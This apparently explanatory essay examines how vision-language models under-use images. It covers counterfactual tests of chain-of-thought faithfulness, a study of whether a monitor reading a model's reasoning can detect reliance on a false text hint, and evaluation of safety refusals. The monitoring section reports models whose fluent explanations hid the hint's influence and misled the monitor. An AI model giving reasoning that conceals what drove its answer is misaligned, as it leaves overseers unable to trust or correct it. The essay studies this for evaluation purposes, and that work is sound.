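The same reasoning could apply to systems that act on images. A program operating a computer might click where the "Cancel" button usually is, even when the window has "Delete" there, and a driving system might assume a road is empty because it usually is. These cases are hypothetical, and results from question answering do not measure how often such systems would fail this way.

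### What a written explanation reveals

A model's confidence and explanation may not show whether it based an answer on the image or guessed. In the chest X-ray audit, confidence was no higher for answers that depended on the marked region than for those that did not. In the training experiments, many responses contained visual claims even though using a different image left the answer unchanged.

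*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tests explanations more directly. A chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object from each photograph, such as a backpack, and measured how far this moved the probabilities of the possible answers:

shift = ½ × Σ |probability before − probability after|

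If the four options started at 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% and ended at 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the shift would be 0.3. The researchers then checked whether the model's explanation for either version mentioned the backpack. If explanations reflect what influences the model's answers, mentions should be more common when the shift is large. The table shows the correlation between mentions and the size of the shift, averaged over eight open models.

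| Dataset | Model explains after answering | Model reasons before answering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A-OKVQA | 0.303 | 0.200 |
| SNLI-VE | 0.264 | 0.129 |

Both kinds of explanation tracked the object's influence only weakly, and reasoning written before the answer did worse for every model on both datasets. Some explanations left out an object whose removal had greatly changed the probabilities, and others mentioned one that had little effect on them.

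Measurement noise probably lowers these correlations. A manual check found errors in about 12% of the edits and 8% of the judgments about mentions. In a control with one model, the editor processed the picture without removing anything. The average shift was 0.079 when the model reasoned first, compared with 0.138 when the editor removed the object. When the model answered first, the shifts were 0.035 and 0.096. Noise therefore made up more of the shift when the model reasoned first, which could account for part of the gap between the columns.

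A simpler score counts an explanation as a failure only if removing the object changed the model's top answer and the explanation didn't mention the object. Scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.96, but such high values mean little. In the control experiment, removing an object changed 9.4% of the top answers when the model answered first, so explanations that never mentioned the object would still have scored about 0.91.

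### Whether a monitor can tell text from image

Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, asked whether a second model can tell from the reasoning what an answer was based on. They used geometry problems in which the whole problem was in the picture, and added a false hint in the text, for instance that a Stanford professor had picked option B. They kept only problems that the model usually solved without a hint. The effect of a hint is

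effect = P(hinted answer | hint) − P(hinted answer | no hint)

Most kinds of hint made the models choose the hinted answer more often, although the image contained everything needed to solve the problem. A monitor then read the models' reasoning. In one version, it was told that there might have been a hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it judged only whether the model had relied mainly on the text or the image.

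The results depended on how the developers had trained the model. Two models trained to reason at length mentioned the hint more often, so a monitor told about hints could often catch them using it. Without that information, the monitor often misclassified their long, fluent explanations as genuine visual reasoning. Two models with ordinary instruction training mentioned hints less often, but their short explanations contained visible contradictions. For example, one calculated an angle of 55° and then chose the hinted answer, 90°.

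That example also shows a weakness of the test. The monitor classified the answer as not based on the image partly because the geometry was wrong. But a model can use a diagram and still reason badly about it, so a monitor that looks for mistakes will miss a plausible guess made without the image and may flag a wrong answer that did use it.

Sánchez Villegas and colleagues also found that models often settle on an answer early and then reinforce it. Written reasoning still helped on these picture-only problems. Before writing anything, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B had the right answer to 108 of 436 problems, about what guessing among four options would give. After reasoning, it had the right answer to 254.

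A hint in the prompt is easier to look for than a text prior, because a prior is not a sentence that the reasoning could quote. If monitors struggle to recognise reliance on a hint that they don't know about, they will probably struggle at least as much with a prior, though this is an inference. The suggestion by Asadi and colleagues that the same model may ignore images in one field and use them in another is also an inference. They observed that descriptions of missing images looked no different from descriptions of real ones. *SPD-Faith Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning about small differences between images, separates failures to perceive a difference from failures to connect perception with reasoning.

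### Overlooking a hazard and ignoring safety training

Uneven image use also complicates tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. In *Revisiting VLLM Safety Evaluation*, Yu, Bae and Moon give an example that pairs a picture meant to show a hacker with a question about the equipment and setup needed to achieve "the look of the person in the image". The model described a dark hooded cloak and a mask. The usual scoring marked this answer as unsafe, although it contained nothing about hacking.

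Their protocol sorts responses in three steps:

1. Set aside responses that describe something not in the image.
2. Check whether the response deals with the hazard. If it is harmless but doesn't, label it "not safety-grounded".
3. Apply the benchmark's usual safe or unsafe label to the rest. A bare refusal counts as having recognised the hazard.

Yu and colleagues applied this to six older models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, on two benchmarks, with OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge. Of the harmless oversights, meaning the responses o4-mini labelled as not safety-grounded, 83% to 94% on VLSBench and 60% to 85% on SIUO had counted as unsafe under the usual scoring.

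In a separate experiment, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision refused 76.2% of 500 harmful combinations of image and question. Adding a caption that named the hazard raised the refusal rate to 85.6%, and adding an accurate caption about harmless parts of the same picture lowered it to 61.6%. The images and questions stayed the same, so the model's tendency to refuse depended on which parts of the scene the caption described.

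A model that recognises a hazard and helps anyway needs better safety training, while one that overlooks the hazard needs to use the image better. Improving image use alone could make the second model refuse more often, or it could show that the model still helps when it recognises a hazard. A good safety score on subtle images therefore may not hold for obvious ones.

Overlooking part of an image can also cause harm. If someone photographs two cleaning products and asks how much of each to mix, a model that doesn't notice that one is bleach could give dangerous advice even if it applies its safety training correctly.

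### Objections

The most obvious objection is that some image use is better than none. In the example, the random reader misses 52.5 findings and the model that always says "no" misses 100, so the random reader would be safer if people relied on both equally. It is riskier only if people rely on it more, and the example shows how much more they would have to rely on it.

Suppose a clinician who reads a scan misses 10 of the 100 findings, and accepts the model's answer without reading on a share r of the scans, chosen at random. The expected number of missed findings is

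always "no": 10 × (1 − r) + 100 × r = 10 + 90r

random reader: 10 × (1 − r) + 52.5 × r = 10 + 42.5r

The random reader does more harm only if clinicians rely on it more than about 2.1 times (90 / 42.5) as often as on the first model. If they accepted 20% of the first model's answers and 60% of the random reader's, they would miss 28 findings with the first model and 35.5 with the random reader. The studies of clinicians do not show whether reliance differs by that much.

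A model that ignores images can do more harm than one that uses them occasionally if nobody tests it. Its failure is easy to detect, but only if someone checks for it. In ordinary use, it has a 35% chance of being right on ten random scans in a row, compared with 46% for the random reader and 60% for the full reader, so users could come to trust any of the three after a short trial. The claim that occasional use is more dangerous therefore applies mainly where basic testing would have removed the model that ignores images.

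Another objection is that relying on priors is rational. Suppose 1% of patients have a finding, and a reader is right 95% of the time both when it is present and when it is absent. Even when the reader sees what looks like the finding, it should conclude that the finding is probably absent. Among 1,000 patients, there would be 9.5 correct positive readings and 49.5 false ones, so a positive reading would be correct only 16% of the time. If the reader always reported the more probable answer, it would answer "no" for every patient and miss all ten cases.

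The reader's answers would then look the same as those of a model that ignores images, so missing rare findings is not by itself evidence of poor image use. But the reader would give a probability of 16% after a suspicious scan and 0.05% after one that looked clear, while a model that ignored the image would stay at 1%. A clinic that followed up every scan above 10% would find nearly all the cases with the reader and none with the model. The objection is a good reason to examine probabilities and to set the threshold by how harmful a missed finding would be, but it doesn't justify a model's failure to change its probabilities in response to the image.

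People also use context and miss things they don't expect. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* recounts an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched CT scans for lung nodules. The last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and about 83% of them failed to notice it. It is therefore unfair to expect a model to make full use of every image if no human does.

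A second reader is most useful when its mistakes differ from the first reader's. If a model follows expectations in the same cases as the clinician, the two will tend to miss the same findings. The gorilla experiment concerned attention to a task, not a text prior, so it shows that human readers have blind spots but not that models share them. Testing the clinician and the model on the same unusual cases would show whether their errors overlap.

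### Matching the check to the risk

The risks described here need different checks, and each check leaves something out.

| Risk | Suitable check | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The image never arrives | Confirm that the request contains a valid image of the right kind | Another patient's scan |
| The model ignores every image | A small set of opposite-label swaps | A model that uses only some images |
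| Image use varies between cases | Swaps within each subgroup, compared with a competent reader | A subgroup that nobody thought to test |
| The prior overrides clear evidence | Conflict images and real cases with unexpected findings | Failures limited to less clear evidence |
| A particular answer is a guess | Outputs with and without the image, compared at run time | An answer that depends on the wrong content |

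Even a small swap test within a subgroup can reveal a serious failure. If a competent reader detects 60% of subtle findings, the chance of missing five in a row is about 1%, so a model that misses all five deserves a closer look. Detecting smaller differences takes many more films, which may not exist for a rare disease. Cases can usefully be grouped by finding, how obvious the finding is, type of X-ray machine and view. Someone should judge which cases are obvious independently of the model, because choosing cases it already answers well would hide the problem.

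Images edited to create a conflict may look odd. Real scans with surprising findings avoid that problem and are better evidence about use in a hospital, but they are harder to collect and their labels need careful checking.

Comparing only the final answers with and without the image would achieve little on the thousand scans, although the comparison is attractive as a safeguard because it can run on every case. The random reader always says "no" without an image, so its answer stays the same on 930 scans. These include all 52.5 missed findings but also 877.5 correct answers.

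Comparing probabilities with and without the image works better. Suppose the random reader's probabilities are well calibrated. Adding the image leaves the probability of the finding at 10% on a scan it doesn't read, but lowers it to 0.6% on a scan it reads as clear. A clinician could therefore identify the unread half and read those scans personally.

The same check fails for the selective model, because a scan with a subtle finding that it doesn't detect affects its output in the same way as a clear scan. If its probabilities are calibrated, they fall from 10% to 5.6% on all 930 scans for which it answers "no", including the 50 with subtle findings. The image has changed every output, but the outputs don't distinguish the missed patients from the healthy ones.

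Sensitivity to the whole image can still be informative in some settings. Zhang blurred whole pictures from MMStar, a multiple-choice benchmark, and measured how well a low sensitivity index separated wrong answers from right ones. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the AUC was 0.87 on science questions, but there were only 46. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it was 0.29 on mathematics, so the less sensitive answers were more often right. Anyone using the index to flag wrong answers would have to validate it for each model and task. High sensitivity may also come from the rest of the scene rather than the object in question.

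Even a change caused by the right object can favour the wrong answer. *Visual Evidence Under Cross-Examination* (2026) illustrates this with a photograph of a boy holding a blue umbrella and a woman holding a red one. A close view of the red umbrella should make "red" more probable if the question is about the woman's umbrella, but not if it is about the boy's. The researchers built a benchmark that changes the question and the relevant evidence together, then measures how much of the original effect moves to the newly supported answer:

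transfer = gain for the new answer / gain for the original answer

The transfer measure counts only increases in probability and has a maximum of 1. If the right evidence raised "blue" by 20 points for the first question and "red" by 10 points for the second, the transfer would be 0.5. Among cases where the evidence had helped with the original question, the average with Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 0.512 for a comparison system and 0.651 for the researchers' method. A run-time comparison could detect a change in all of those original cases, but it would not show whether the right evidence would also help when the question was about the other umbrella.
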